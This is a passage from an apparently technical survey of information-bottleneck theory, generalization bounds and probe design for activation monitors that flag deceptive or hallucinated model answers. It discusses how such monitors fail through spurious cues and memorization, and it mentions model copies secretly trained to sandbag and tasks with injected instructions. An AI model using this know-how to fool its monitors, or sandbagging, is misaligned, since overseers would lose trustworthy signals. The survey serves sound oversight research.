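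Korshunova and colleagues' artificial example is more relevant to spurious cues. The label is +1 or −1. One feature ranges from −10 to 10 and its sign always matches the label's, so that one bit is enough for perfect classification. A second feature ranges from −1 to 1, and its sign matches 90% of the time. The trained VIB classifier still relied on both features, so an attacker could cause errors by shifting the second one by 1. Korshunova and colleagues could not say whether the cause was the training procedure, the approximate bounds or something else.

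### Which guarantees the penalty gives

The penalty gives only the accounting kind of guarantee, out of the four kinds, and only as an upper bound. A designer can check the bound in practice by computing the KL term exactly for each answer and averaging it over held-out answers. The limit that McAllester and Stratos proved does not apply, because it concerns lower bounds. The designer can also cover answers from other sources by restricting the encoder. If every mean lies between −2 and 2 and every standard deviation between 0.5 and 1, no input can have a KL term above 3.34 bits per number in the code. A noisy code of 15 numbers then holds at most about 50 bits of information about the activations, whatever inputs the monitor receives.

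By the data processing inequality, the same bound applies to anything the monitor could learn from the activations, such as an answer's topic or the user's identity. At a rate of 0.2 bits, the code would hold almost nothing about a yes-or-no cue that is present in half of all answers. But a monitor needs nearly 1 bit to separate honest from deceptive answers well when the two are equally common, and that is also enough to encode the cue completely. At the rates that worked best on MNIST, 10 to 100 bits, the bound doesn't rule out any yes-or-no cue.

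The rate does not by itself guarantee generalization, because neither it nor the loss accounts for the number of labelled answers the designer had. Theorems that link I(V;Z) to the generalization gap need further conditions. The rate also does not guarantee transfer. The restricted encoder limits how many bits reach the decoder on unfamiliar answers, but the decoder may still decode them incorrectly.

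The penalty also does not guarantee that the encoder keeps the relevant information. If every deceptive answer in the training set is about finance and every honest one is about something else, an encoder that keeps only the topic can have the same rate and training loss as one that keeps only the signs of deception.

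## Generalization bounds that contain the bottleneck term

A generalization bound is a theorem that limits the generalization gap (the expected loss on new data minus the loss on the training data) by an expression that shrinks as the number n of training examples, here labelled answers, grows. The rate does not depend on n. Supporters of the bottleneck hoped for a bound in which the only other important quantity is the information in the code. As before, Z is the code and Y is the label, but X now stands for the encoder's input and φ for the encoder.

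### The 2019 conjecture

Shwartz-Ziv's thesis reprints a 2019 manuscript, written with Amichai Painsky and Tishby, that proposes such a bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

gap² ≤ (2^I(X;Z) + log(2/δ)) / (2n)

The idea comes from counting prediction rules. If a learner can choose among only N rules, a standard result limits the generalization gap to roughly √(ln N / 2n), where n is the number of training examples. An encoder that keeps I(X;Z) bits sorts typical inputs into about 2^I(X;Z) groups. A decoder can label each group yes or no, so N is about 2^(2^I(X;Z)) and ln N is proportional to 2^I(X;Z).

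By this formula, removing one bit from the code lowers the limit on the gap as much as doubling the training set. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, a 5-bit code limits the gap to 0.04 and a 10-bit code to 0.23. Above about 14.3 bits the limit exceeds 1, which is uninformative because two error rates can't differ by more than 1.

The manuscript assumes very large inputs in which each part depends on only a few neighbours, as patches of an image might, so that nearly all inputs are about equally probable. It also acknowledges that a network learns its encoder from the training data, which "can lead to considerable overfitting". The proposed safeguard was the diffusion phase of stochastic gradient descent, but Saxe and colleagues had already found just as much compression in tanh networks trained without batch noise. The manuscript calls the bound a theorem, but Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues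 (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, judged the proof incomplete and restated the bound as a conjecture.

### An encoder that memorizes its labels

Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019), in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, examined the idea in two steps. They first considered inputs with a low entropy H, which could be the codes from an encoder that nobody trained on the labelled data. For a yes-or-no label, they proved that the gap stays below ε with probability 1 − δ if

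n ≥ (2^(6H/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

The exponential benefit of compression is therefore real for a fixed encoder, but the exponent also contains 1/ε, which the 2019 formula lacks. Provably, no better analysis can remove it. For example, an input might take one value 99% of the time, with the other 1% spread evenly over many rare values. Even with a total entropy of only 1 bit, there can be about 2⁹² rare values. If their labels follow no pattern, a learner that guesses on all of them has an error of 0.5%. To reduce that to 0.25%, it has to see about half of them, which takes more than 10²⁷ examples. Entropy is an average, so a low entropy does not rule out a long tail of rare inputs. Assuming that all inputs are about equally probable would rule out such a tail, but that assumption holds only in the limit of infinitely large inputs, where the entropy is also infinite.

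The second step was a counterexample for learned encoders. The encoder outputs the correct label for every training input and anything for other inputs. Suppose the training set has 10,000 answers, half of them deceptive, and the encoder outputs 1 for those deceptive answers and 0 for everything else. Its code has two values, so it holds at most 1 bit. On the training set it holds exactly 1 bit and determines the label, so it is an ideal solution of the bottleneck objective. The 2019 formula limits its gap to 0.017. But on new answers the code is always 0, so the monitor misses every deceptive one. If half of the new answers are deceptive, the gap is 0.5.

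I(X;Z) measures the size of the code but doesn't limit the complexity of the rule that produces it. Earlier bounds by Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010) and by Vera, Piantanida and Vega (2018) cover learned encoders, but they contain a constant larger than 1/p, where p is the probability of the rarest input. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues point out that such a bound becomes useful only when the training set is large enough to contain every possible input several times. No text training set is that large. They suggest learning the compressed features without labels instead, an approach that learning theory had not yet analyzed.

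### Two theorems from 2023

The first theorem of Kawaguchi and colleagues covers an encoder chosen independently of the training set. With high probability,

gap ≤ G₃ √[(I(X;Z|Y) ln 2 + G₂) / n] + G₁/√n

The factors G₁, G₂ and G₃ grow at most logarithmically as n increases. This formula differs from the 2019 one in two ways. The information now appears directly instead of as an exponent, and the relevant quantity is no longer I(X;Z) but I(X;Z|Y), the surplus beyond the label that the conditional entropy bottleneck penalizes. The two are related by

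I(X;Z) = I(X;Z|Y) + I(Z;Y)

so a code can reduce I(X;Z|Y) to zero and still determine the label, which is impossible for I(X;Z).

The proof separates codes that are typical for their label from atypical ones, which are rare enough to add only a term of order 1/√n. There are about 2^I(X;Z|Y) typical codes. A result on how far observed frequencies stray from their probabilities then gives a generalization gap that depends on the logarithm of this number.

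The second theorem allows the encoder to learn from the training set S. The leading term becomes

√[(I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S)) ln 2 / n]

and G₁ now also grows with the square root of I(φ;S). This new quantity measures how much the encoder reveals about the data that trained it, averaged over all the training sets that might have been drawn. It is zero if training returns the same encoder every time. In the counterexample it is at least about one bit for each stored label, or 10,000 bits, so the theorem correctly gives no reassurance there.

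A designer can evaluate the second theorem's bound at any layer and use the lowest value. At deeper layers, the encoder has more weights and depends more on the training data, while the code holds less information about the input. At the output layer, only the term for dependence on the training data remains, so the bound has no bottleneck term. Kawaguchi and colleagues conclude that controlling the information the code holds about the input is one way to control the generalization gap, "although it is not the only or necessary way".

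Both theorems assume finitely many inputs and encoders, as on any computer. When the information would be infinite, the designer can round the activations and compute the information from the rounded values. This adds 2C to the bound, where C is the most that rounding can change the loss. Coarser bins lower the information but raise C, so the choice of bins can no longer lower the number of bits without a penalty, as it could in the 2017 curves.

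The factors G₁ to G₃ stay nearly constant as n grows, but they can be large, so figures computed from the leading term alone are optimistic. Suppose an encoder passes on 2²⁰ equally likely inputs unchanged, and half of them are deceptive in no particular pattern. I(X;Z|Y) is then 19 bits. A decoder that memorizes 10,000 training examples and guesses on all other inputs has a generalization gap of almost 0.5, but the leading term, √(19 ln 2 / 10,000), is only 0.036. The omitted factors must therefore raise the bound to more than 13 times the leading term.

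### Which theorem applies to a monitor

A frozen language model is a fixed encoder with respect to the probe's labels if its training data did not include the labelled answers. Kawaguchi and colleagues mention that their first theorem can be applied in this way to features learned on other data. But the frozen model hardly compresses. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that its last-token activations identify the text, so I(X;Z|Y) equals the entropy of the answers given the label. If that is 1,000 bits, the bound's leading term is 0.26 for 10,000 labelled answers and 1.5 for 300.

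The monitor's own bottleneck can lower I(X;Z|Y), and then it matters how the designer obtained that bottleneck. A bottleneck computed from other data, such as principal components of unrelated answers, still counts as fixed, while one trained on the probe's labels, as in the variational bottleneck, is a learned encoder. Selecting directions from a fixed list falls between these cases. If a designer picks 15 directions from a list of 100, as in a simplified version of Yoo and Skapars's search, there are about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ possible choices, so the encoder can carry at most 58 bits about the labels. The table assumes that the code holds 10 bits about the input beyond the label and that n is 10,000.

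| How the designer obtained the bottleneck | Dependence on the training data (bits) | Leading term |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 0 | 0.026 |
| 15 directions picked from a fixed list of 100 | up to 58 | up to 0.069 |
| Weights trained on the labels | 10,000 | 0.83 |

A bound of 0.83 on the generalization gap is useless, since a monitor that guesses at random is wrong only half the time. Yet 10,000 bits is a modest amount of dependence, about a sixth of a bit for each of the 61,440 weights in a linear map from 4,096 activations to 15 numbers.

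For a learned encoder whose output is random when in use, the bound in the second theorem has a further term that grows linearly with H(Z|X,Y), the entropy that the noise adds. Since I(X;Z|Y) + H(Z|X,Y) = H(Z|Y), noise that hides the input lowers I(X;Z|Y) but can raise H(Z|X,Y) by as much or more. A low rate therefore does not guarantee a variational monitor a low bound on its generalization gap.

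### Ten thousand held-out answers

A designer can avoid all of these quantities by keeping some labelled answers out of training. Once the monitor is fixed, its errors on those answers are independent trials. Hoeffding's inequality, which Kawaguchi and colleagues use in their own proof for the case of a single fixed predictor, then says how far the measured error rate can be from the true one. With 95% confidence, the difference is at most

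√(ln 40 / (2n))

The margin for 10,000 held-out answers is 0.014. Its formula does not include the encoder, the code or any hidden factor. The margin is about half the leading term for a fixed 10-bit bottleneck, and a sixtieth of the leading term for a learned bottleneck with 10,000 bits of dependence.

The designer cannot train on held-out answers, whereas the theorems allow training on every labelled answer. Holding answers out can still give a comparable margin when labels are scarce. With 300 labelled answers and a fixed 10-bit bottleneck, the leading term in the theorems' bound is 0.15 before the omitted factors. Holding back 100 of those answers gives a margin of 0.14 and leaves 200 for training.

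The test answers must also play no part in choosing the monitor. If a designer compares 1,000 monitors on the same 10,000 answers and picks the best, the margin has to allow for the chance that one of them scored well by luck. Replacing ln 40 with ln 40,000 does this, and increases the margin only from 0.014 to 0.023.

For oversight, the error rate on deceptive answers usually matters more than the average error rate. If only 100 of the 10,000 held-out answers are deceptive, the margin for the share of them that the monitor misses is 0.14. Testing on more deceptive answers would narrow this margin, but using a smaller code would not. Like the theorems, the test applies only to answers from the same source as the test set, and monitors often fail on answers from other sources.

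### Description length and the encoder term

I(φ;S) is hard to measure because it depends on training sets that the designer never drew. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, linked it to description length, the number of bits needed to transmit something under an agreed code. If θ denotes the encoder's weights, stored with finite precision, then

I(φ;S) ≤ H(φ) ≤ H(θ) ≤ average description length of θ

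The information an encoder carries about the data is at most the encoder's entropy, which is at most the average length of a code describing its weights. The 61,440 weights above take 16 bits each, so their description length is at most 983,040 bits. With this number as the encoder term, bringing the leading term below 0.1 would take about 68 million labelled answers. A useful bound therefore needs an encoder with a much shorter description, such as one chosen from a fixed list.

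Yang and colleagues proposed a way to estimate the description length from training itself. Imagine a sender who transmits the training labels to a receiver who already has the inputs and the training program:

1. The sender transmits a first small block of labels without any model, so each label costs the logarithm of the number of classes.
2. Both sides train the same model on the labels transmitted so far.
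3. The sender encodes the next block with that model's predictions, so well-predicted labels cost little, and both sides train again.
4. When all labels have arrived, the receiver can train the final model too, although nobody ever sent its weights.

The prequential regret is the total number of bits used to transmit the labels minus the final model's loss on all of them. If transmission takes 3,000 bits and the final loss adds up to 200 bits, the regret is 2,800 bits. Yang and colleagues prove that, on average, the regret is at least as large as the description length of the weights for a receiver who has the inputs. If training is random, they subtract the bits due to that randomness.

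The proof requires the final model to give the training labels at least as much probability as an ideal reader could infer from the inputs and the weights. This condition fails when the model fits poorly. It also fails under strong memorization, where the weights nearly identify the labels, so the theorem does not cover the situation in the 2019 counterexample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check the condition directly for a realistic network. The regret also does not limit the encoder term itself, because I(φ;S) includes what the encoder has learned from the inputs, which the receiver already has.

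To test the regret in practice, they trained 540 residual networks on CIFAR-10 with various depths, batch sizes and amounts of weight decay, and recorded each network's generalization gap. Kawaguchi and colleagues had earlier trained 540 networks over the same range of settings. The table gives each measure's correlation with the gap. All rows except the last come from the earlier networks.

| Measure | Gap in loss | Gap in error rate |
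|---|---|---|
| I(X;Z), average over layers | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| I(X;Z), lowest layer | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Information in all the weights about the training set | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| I(X;Z\|Y) + I(φ;S), lowest layer | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| The same sum, with I(φ;S) averaged over initializations | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Prequential regret | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Yang and colleagues omit the fifth row, the best earlier result, from their comparison. The measures also differ less when judged only by how well they rank the networks. The rank correlation with the gap in loss is 0.85 for the average of I(X;Z) over layers, 0.86 for the best sum and 0.88 for the regret. Adding the encoder term to the plain bottleneck measure therefore barely improves the ranking.

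Kawaguchi and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on 180 networks that sorted points in a plane into five classes. The sum of the two terms had a correlation of only 0.02 with the generalization gap. The correlation rose to 0.41 after they rescaled the encoder term to have the same average as I(X;Z|Y), but the theorem does not permit this rescaling. I(X;Z|Y) alone had a correlation of 0.38. All of these information values are estimates that depend on added noise or on a Gaussian approximation to the distribution of weights.

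The regret tracks the generalization gap because the model predicts each block before training on that block's labels, so the description length is a sum of losses on new data. Subtracting the training loss gives something close to a generalization gap, accumulated over 40 stages of training. The high correlation is good evidence that the regret is a useful diagnostic for designers who cannot spare a test set, but weaker evidence that short descriptions cause good generalization. On CIFAR-100, the regret also followed the gap closely across 99 networks, except for three badly underfitted ones where the regret was negative.

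Yang and colleagues also derive bounds on the test error from the regret, but as stated these never exclude an error of 100%. The bounds apply to examples split at random into training and test sets, and their proof adds the number of bits needed to describe the split. With 10,000 examples in each set, this is about 19,992 bits. If a set of predictions is wrong on exactly half of the 20,000 examples, the chance that all the errors fall in the test set is about 2^−19,992. The added bits loosen the bounds enough to allow an event that rare, so the bounds permit an error of 100% even if the regret is zero.

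### A prior that cannot tell training from test

Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski replace the bottleneck term in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*. They argue that I(X;Z) ignores the structure of the encoder and that existing bounds that contain it are unconvincing, including the one by Kawaguchi and colleagues. In the 2018 bound by Vera and colleagues, for instance, another term is proportional to the number of possible codes divided by √n. If a code consists of 15 numbers of 16 bits each, there are 2²⁴⁰ possible codes, so that term is far larger than all the others.

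Their own bound imagines a second set of n examples that played no part in training. It considers the codes of all 2n examples together and compares their distribution with a prior. This prior must be symmetric, which means that swapping training examples with test examples in the prescribed way leaves it unchanged. For K classes, the bound has the form

gap ≤ 2 √[(2M + K + 2) / n]

where M is the KL divergence from the actual joint distribution of the codes to the symmetric prior, in nats.

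M is small if the encoder treats training and test examples alike. But the memorizing encoder outputs 1 for deceptive answers from the training set and 0 for those from the test set. A symmetric prior does not distinguish training examples from test examples, so it spreads its probability over both possibilities, and M grows in proportion to the number of memorized labels. The bound therefore correctly stays large however many examples there are. It also remains finite for noiseless encoders with continuous codes and can reflect the clustering that Goldfeld and colleagues observed.

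The rate of a variational bottleneck is also a KL divergence to a prior, but it is a sum of separate terms for each training input, so it cannot show whether the encoder treats unfamiliar inputs differently. Sefidgaran and colleagues used their result to motivate data-dependent priors and reported that well-chosen ones had advantages over the usual fixed prior in simulations.

The bound is still a weaker guarantee than a held-out test. With two classes and 10,000 examples, it is 0.04 even if M is zero, about three times the held-out margin. M is the total for all 20,000 codes, so an M of 100 nats, or 0.005 per example, raises the bound to 0.29.

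Bounds based on what the weights reveal about the data can also fail when the learner generalizes well. *Tighter CMI-based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi, 2025) discusses convex learning problems in which every efficient learner must reveal so much about the data that such a bound stays roughly constant as the target error shrinks. The paper instead projects the weights onto a few random directions, rounds the result by adding noise, and bounds the generalization gap of this simplified model. For one such family of problems, this limits the original model's average gap to 8/√n for n training examples, or 0.08 for 10,000. The result concerns compressed weights and does not require the learner to compress its representation of the input.

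## Linguistic probes: should a probe be restricted?

Designers narrow a probe in the hope that it will have to read a property from the activations because it lacks the capacity to learn anything else. Researchers who probe language models for grammar have argued since 2019 about whether to use the simplest possible probe or the strongest one available. Their arguments apply to any label, including deception.

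### Random tags for words

Part-of-speech tagging means labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, do this with about 97% accuracy. ELMo's activations may represent grammar, or the probe may have learned which tag usually goes with which word.

To separate these explanations, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45. Each word kept its tag in every sentence, so a probe could predict the tag only by recognizing the word and remembering its tag. The paper defined selectivity as accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones.

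| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, at most 45 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not stop the probe from memorizing. A narrow hidden layer reduced memorization somewhat and lowered accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points. This supports compressing a probe, but restricting it can also hide information that the activations contain. When the probe had to find the word on which each word depends grammatically, the simplest design reached 89.0%, and one with two hidden layers reached 93.9%.

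A control task for a deception monitor could give each role-playing scenario a random label. If the probe can then predict that label for new answers from the same scenarios, it can recognize scenarios, and its score on real deception may partly reflect this. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of this kind. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed, which happens more often for states from early in the reasoning. A probe could therefore score well by reading only the position. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model.

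### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between reading a property and learning the task. If probing means estimating the mutual information between activations X and a label Y, any probe gives a lower bound on it, as the decoder of a variational bottleneck does. A better probe has a lower log loss and gives a tighter bound, so restricting the probe can only make the estimate worse. They also objected to control tasks, because a lookup table that returns each word's tag from the training set solves them without learning any weights. Selectivity therefore penalizes memory, although memory is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) adds the practical objection that its probe ranked last by selectivity after ranking first on another test. It ranked last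 because the probe, which prompts a language model for the tags, reached 74.48% on random tags.

Pimentel and colleagues' main theorem is more troubling for monitors. Let S be the sentence from which the model computes X. If no two sentences produce the same activations, someone could in principle recover S from X. Applying the data processing inequality in both directions gives

I(S;Y) ≥ I(X;Y) ≥ I(S;Y)

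so the two quantities are equal. The activations hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the model. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that activations are unique. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved this for decoder-only models.

Pimentel and colleagues' own measurements show that real probes are not perfect. They compared BERT, a transformer that takes context into account, with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's activations identify the word, so they must hold at least as much information about its tag as fastText's vectors do. Yet in Turkish, the best of 50 probes on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the tag, compared with 0.23 for fastText. BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the cases where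 it did worse to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set. They concluded that researchers should study how easy information is to extract, but left open how to measure that.

### Charging for the probe

One measure is the number of bits needed to send the labels to a receiver who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) computes this in two ways.

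The online code is the block-by-block transmission that Yang and colleagues later used for whole networks, with a probe in place of the network. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the total length is

t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. Voita and Titov used ELMo and 950,028 tagged words. The first block was 0.1% of these, at 5.49 bits per tag, and each further block roughly doubled the amount sent. If the activations make a property easy to read, the probe learns it from the early blocks and the rest cost little.

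The variational code instead charges for the probe's weights directly. Both sides agree on a prior distribution α over the weights, and training produces a second distribution β. The total length is

D(β‖α) + average over β of [−Σ log₂ p(y|x)]

A weight that can vary without harming the predictions takes few bits to send. The formula resembles the loss of the variational bottleneck, which also adds a KL divergence to a prediction loss. But this method penalizes the weights that the probe applies to every input, whereas the bottleneck penalizes the code for each input. This method therefore penalizes memorizing labels, which the bottleneck's rate can fail to measure.

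Voita and Titov applied both codes to the real and random tags, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Each cell gives the result for real tags, then for random tags.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors without context) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
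| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, because a random tag depends only on the word, while a real tag can also depend on context. The codes for the real tags were still shorter. At layer 1, the online code took about 0.1 bits per real tag and over half a bit per random one.

The variational method also removes units that the probe doesn't need, so a designer who uses it doesn't have to choose the bottleneck's width by hand. At layer 1, it kept 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for real tags, and 272 and 260 for random ones. Across ten probe settings at layer 0, ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order in eight, while ranking them by description length gave the right order in all ten.

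### Information that a given reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made the reader part of the definition. Choose a family V of predictors, such as all logistic probes. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average log loss that any member of V can reach when given X, and H_V(Y) the lowest it can reach without X. The usable information is

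I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If the predictor family V contains every possible predictor, V-information is the ordinary mutual information. For smaller families, the data processing inequality can fail, because processing data can increase the information a predictor can use. For example, an encrypted message contains the same information as the plain text to a reader with unlimited computing power, but almost none that a normal reader can use until it is decrypted.

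The same thing can happen inside a network. Suppose two activations are each +1 or −1 at random, and the label indicates whether they differ. Together they determine the label, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit. A logistic probe adds up weighted inputs, so it can't do better than guessing, and the usable information for this family is zero. If the next layer multiplies the two activations, a logistic probe on the product recovers the full bit.

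Selecting directions does not help in this way. A logistic probe on 15 directions computes w·(Px), where P is the projection. This equals (Pᵀw)·x, which a probe on all 4,096 activations could also compute. On any given distribution, the projection therefore can't add information that logistic probes can use. The gain that Yoo and Skapars found on sandbagging must have come from how the probe was fitted.

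Restricting the family also makes the quantity easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove an error bound that typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N samples and grows with the complexity of V. McAllester and Stratos's limit does not apply because it concerns mutual information with no restriction on the reader. But the bound is loose. For predictors that never give a label a probability below 0.01, the margin with 10,000 answers at 95% confidence is 0.36 bits even before adding the complexity term, and a yes-or-no label has at most 1 bit.

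### Why read activations if the prompt contains everything?

One answer, based on usable information, is that the model has already done work on the prompt that a small text classifier would have to repeat. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), which studies systems that describe activations in English, gives another answer that holds even for a reader with unlimited computing power.

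Let S now be the transcript so far, X the activations at all layers and positions, and θ the model's weights. Anyone who knows θ can compute X from S, and can also recover S from X. Therefore

I(Y;X|θ) = I(Y;S|θ)

and activations add nothing. A reader who does not know the weights is in a different position, because the activations also reveal something about the weights. I(Y;X) can then be larger than I(Y;S).

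Suppose a developer has secretly trained half of all copies of a model to underperform on tests, and a monitor has to identify which kind of copy is running. Both kinds receive the same prompt, so the prompt carries no information about which kind it is. The activations can differ even before the model answers, and could carry up to 1 bit.

This argument shows only that activations can help. Denamganaï proves that if the transcript alone settles a question, such as whether the user mentioned a trademark, activations can't hold more information about it than the transcript does. The advantage of activations also shrinks if the designer has many labelled answers from the same model. With the weights fixed, some text classifier would predict as well as the best probe, and the designer could use the labels to find it. Activations may then reduce the labels and computation needed, but they wouldn't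 improve the best achievable predictions.

Experiments have given mixed answers. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks, a reader learned nothing from descriptions of a model's activations beyond what was in the input text. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or another model's. On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, probes using the model's own activations did better for facts but not for mathematical reasoning.

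### Original computations against replayed ones

In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether a monitor needs the activations from the run that produced the behaviour. They asked four models to judge who was in the wrong in stories from online forums, both with and without a hint that favoured one answer. They used only cases in which the model gave the favoured answer when it had the hint, and the monitor had to predict whether the answer would have been different without the hint.

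The monitors were small sets of extra weights, called adapters, attached to the monitored model. They became active only after the model had answered, and could read the activations of the whole conversation. In a preliminary test, a monitor could identify the sign of a random vector added to the activations, which it could not have inferred from any text.

Oldfield and colleagues then trained separate monitors on three altered versions of the conversation, always with the labels from the original run. The first version paraphrased the story, the second kept the exact text but put the whole conversation in a single user message, and the third kept the text and format but added a system prompt (a standing instruction) describing the conversation as a replay. The table gives the mean AUROC over five runs. The logit margin is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers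 in the original run.

| What the monitor reads | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin only | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original activations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The original activations gave the best average for every model, but their lead over the best altered version was only 0.004 to 0.014. For Gemma-4-12B, the lead's 95% confidence interval included zero. In a second task, two of the models reviewed code changes that contained an injected instruction to accept them. The lead there was about 0.01 for both.

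The small difference does not refute the argument about unknown weights. The altered conversations passed through the same model, so their activations also depended on its weights. The experiment therefore measured the value of the original run and did not compare activations with text read by an outsider.

It also shows that a compressed monitor can have a good average and still do much worse on some inputs. The logit margin is a single number, and in the forum task its average AUROC was within 0.013 to 0.046 of the full monitor's. But its AUROC was up to 0.275 lower on stories where paraphrasing changed the label than on the others. The full monitor also did worse on those stories, but it still had the highest average for every model. On the code task, the margin scored 0.38 below the full monitor for Qwen3-14B and slightly above it on average for Gemma-4-12B, which had less training data.

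### From an accessible property to a flag

Success on held-out answers shows that a linear probe can recover the label from the activations for answers of that kind. For a deception monitor, high selectivity does not establish that the activations encode deception, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes it as a sign that activations genuinely encode the probed property. If the deceptive answers in a dataset are all longer than the honest ones, a linear probe can separate them by length. A linear probe would do poorly on random labels, so selectivity would be high, and the description length would be short because the rule is simple. But the monitor would flag long honest answers and miss short deceptive ones.

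Accessible information may also play no part in the model's behaviour. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, built a probe with the same form as one of BERT's attention heads, the components that combine information from different words. It extracted 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits of information about the grammatical structure of an English sentence. But none of BERT's own heads produced a pattern that closely resembled that structure.

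A restricted probe's failure is also ambiguous, since the property may be absent or only hard to read. Training a stronger probe on the same activations can help distinguish these cases. If the stronger probe succeeds, the property was present but the restricted probe could not read it. If both succeed, the designer has a reason to use the one that needs less compute. Restricting the probe does not show that the monitor's flag is reliable in either case. The designer still has to measure the flag's error rates on held-out labelled answers that resemble those the monitor will check.

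## VIB-Probe and InfoRM: two monitors trained with a variational bottleneck

Two recent systems apply the variational bottleneck to the internals of large models. VIB-Probe flags false statements about images. InfoRM scores a chatbot's answers during training and warns when the chatbot starts to exploit the scores. Both did better than comparable systems in most of their developers' tests. The developers credit information bottleneck theory for these results, but most of their experiments changed something else along with the bottleneck.

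### A detector that reads every attention head

A vision-language model answers questions about an image in text, and it hallucinates when it describes something the image does not show. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a detector for such answers in *VIB-Probe*. The detector takes as input the outputs of all the model's attention heads at one token, usually the last token of an answer or sentence. For LLaVA-v1.5-7B, one of the four models they tested, this input is 131,072 numbers, because the model has 32 layers with 32 heads each and every head outputs 128 numbers.

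An encoder with layers of 1,024, 512 and 256 units reduces these inputs to a mean and a standard deviation for each of the 256 numbers in a code. A linear classifier turns the code into a hallucination score. Training minimizes the classification loss plus β times the KL penalty, with β rising from zero to at most 0.0003. After training, the detector drops the noise and uses only the means, so the rate would not limit the information in its code.

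The encoder is far larger than a linear probe, with about 134 million weights in its first layer alone. On one benchmark, M-HalDetect, Zhang and colleagues trained it on about 2,560 annotated samples. A code of 256 numbers does not stop an encoder that large from memorizing its training labels.

### Results on four benchmarks

POPE consists of questions about whether an object is present in an image, and AMBER also has questions about attributes and relations. M-HalDetect contains image descriptions in which experts marked about a quarter of the passages as hallucinated. COCO-Caption contains captions for 2,000 photographs.

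The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), averaged over four models. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, and the AUPRC averages it over all flagging thresholds. Random flagging scores about 50% on POPE and 25% on M-HalDetect. DHCP, the strongest competing detector on average, uses how the model distributes its attention over the image.

| Benchmark | Probe on the last layer | DHCP | VIB-Probe |
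|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 94.14 | 94.25 | 95.56 |
| AMBER | 74.30 | 82.95 | 84.28 |
| M-HalDetect | 70.54 | 78.52 | 80.41 |
| COCO-Caption | 62.64 | 64.73 | 67.29 |

VIB-Probe leads DHCP by 1.3 to 2.6 points. It came first in 30 of 32 comparisons, counting each model and each metric (AUPRC and AUROC) separately. But Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds, so it is unclear how much of this small lead is due to chance. They also describe only training and validation sets, so if they chose any settings on the validation sets, the reported scores are somewhat too high.

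For POPE and AMBER, VIB-Probe paired each question with both "Yes" and "No" and labelled one of them as hallucinated, rather than using answers the models had generated. (The appendix reverses the labels, presumably by accident.) The COCO captions all came from LLaVA-v1.5, so the other three models apparently processed captions they had not written. An operator needs to detect false answers that the model itself produced, and a detector that recognizes supplied ones may not recognize those.

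### Removing the KL term

The best evidence that the bottleneck helps comes from an ablation in which Zhang and colleagues trained the same network without the KL term. The last column shows the simple probe for comparison. All figures are AUPRC.

| Model and benchmark | VIB-Probe | Without the KL term | Probe on the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
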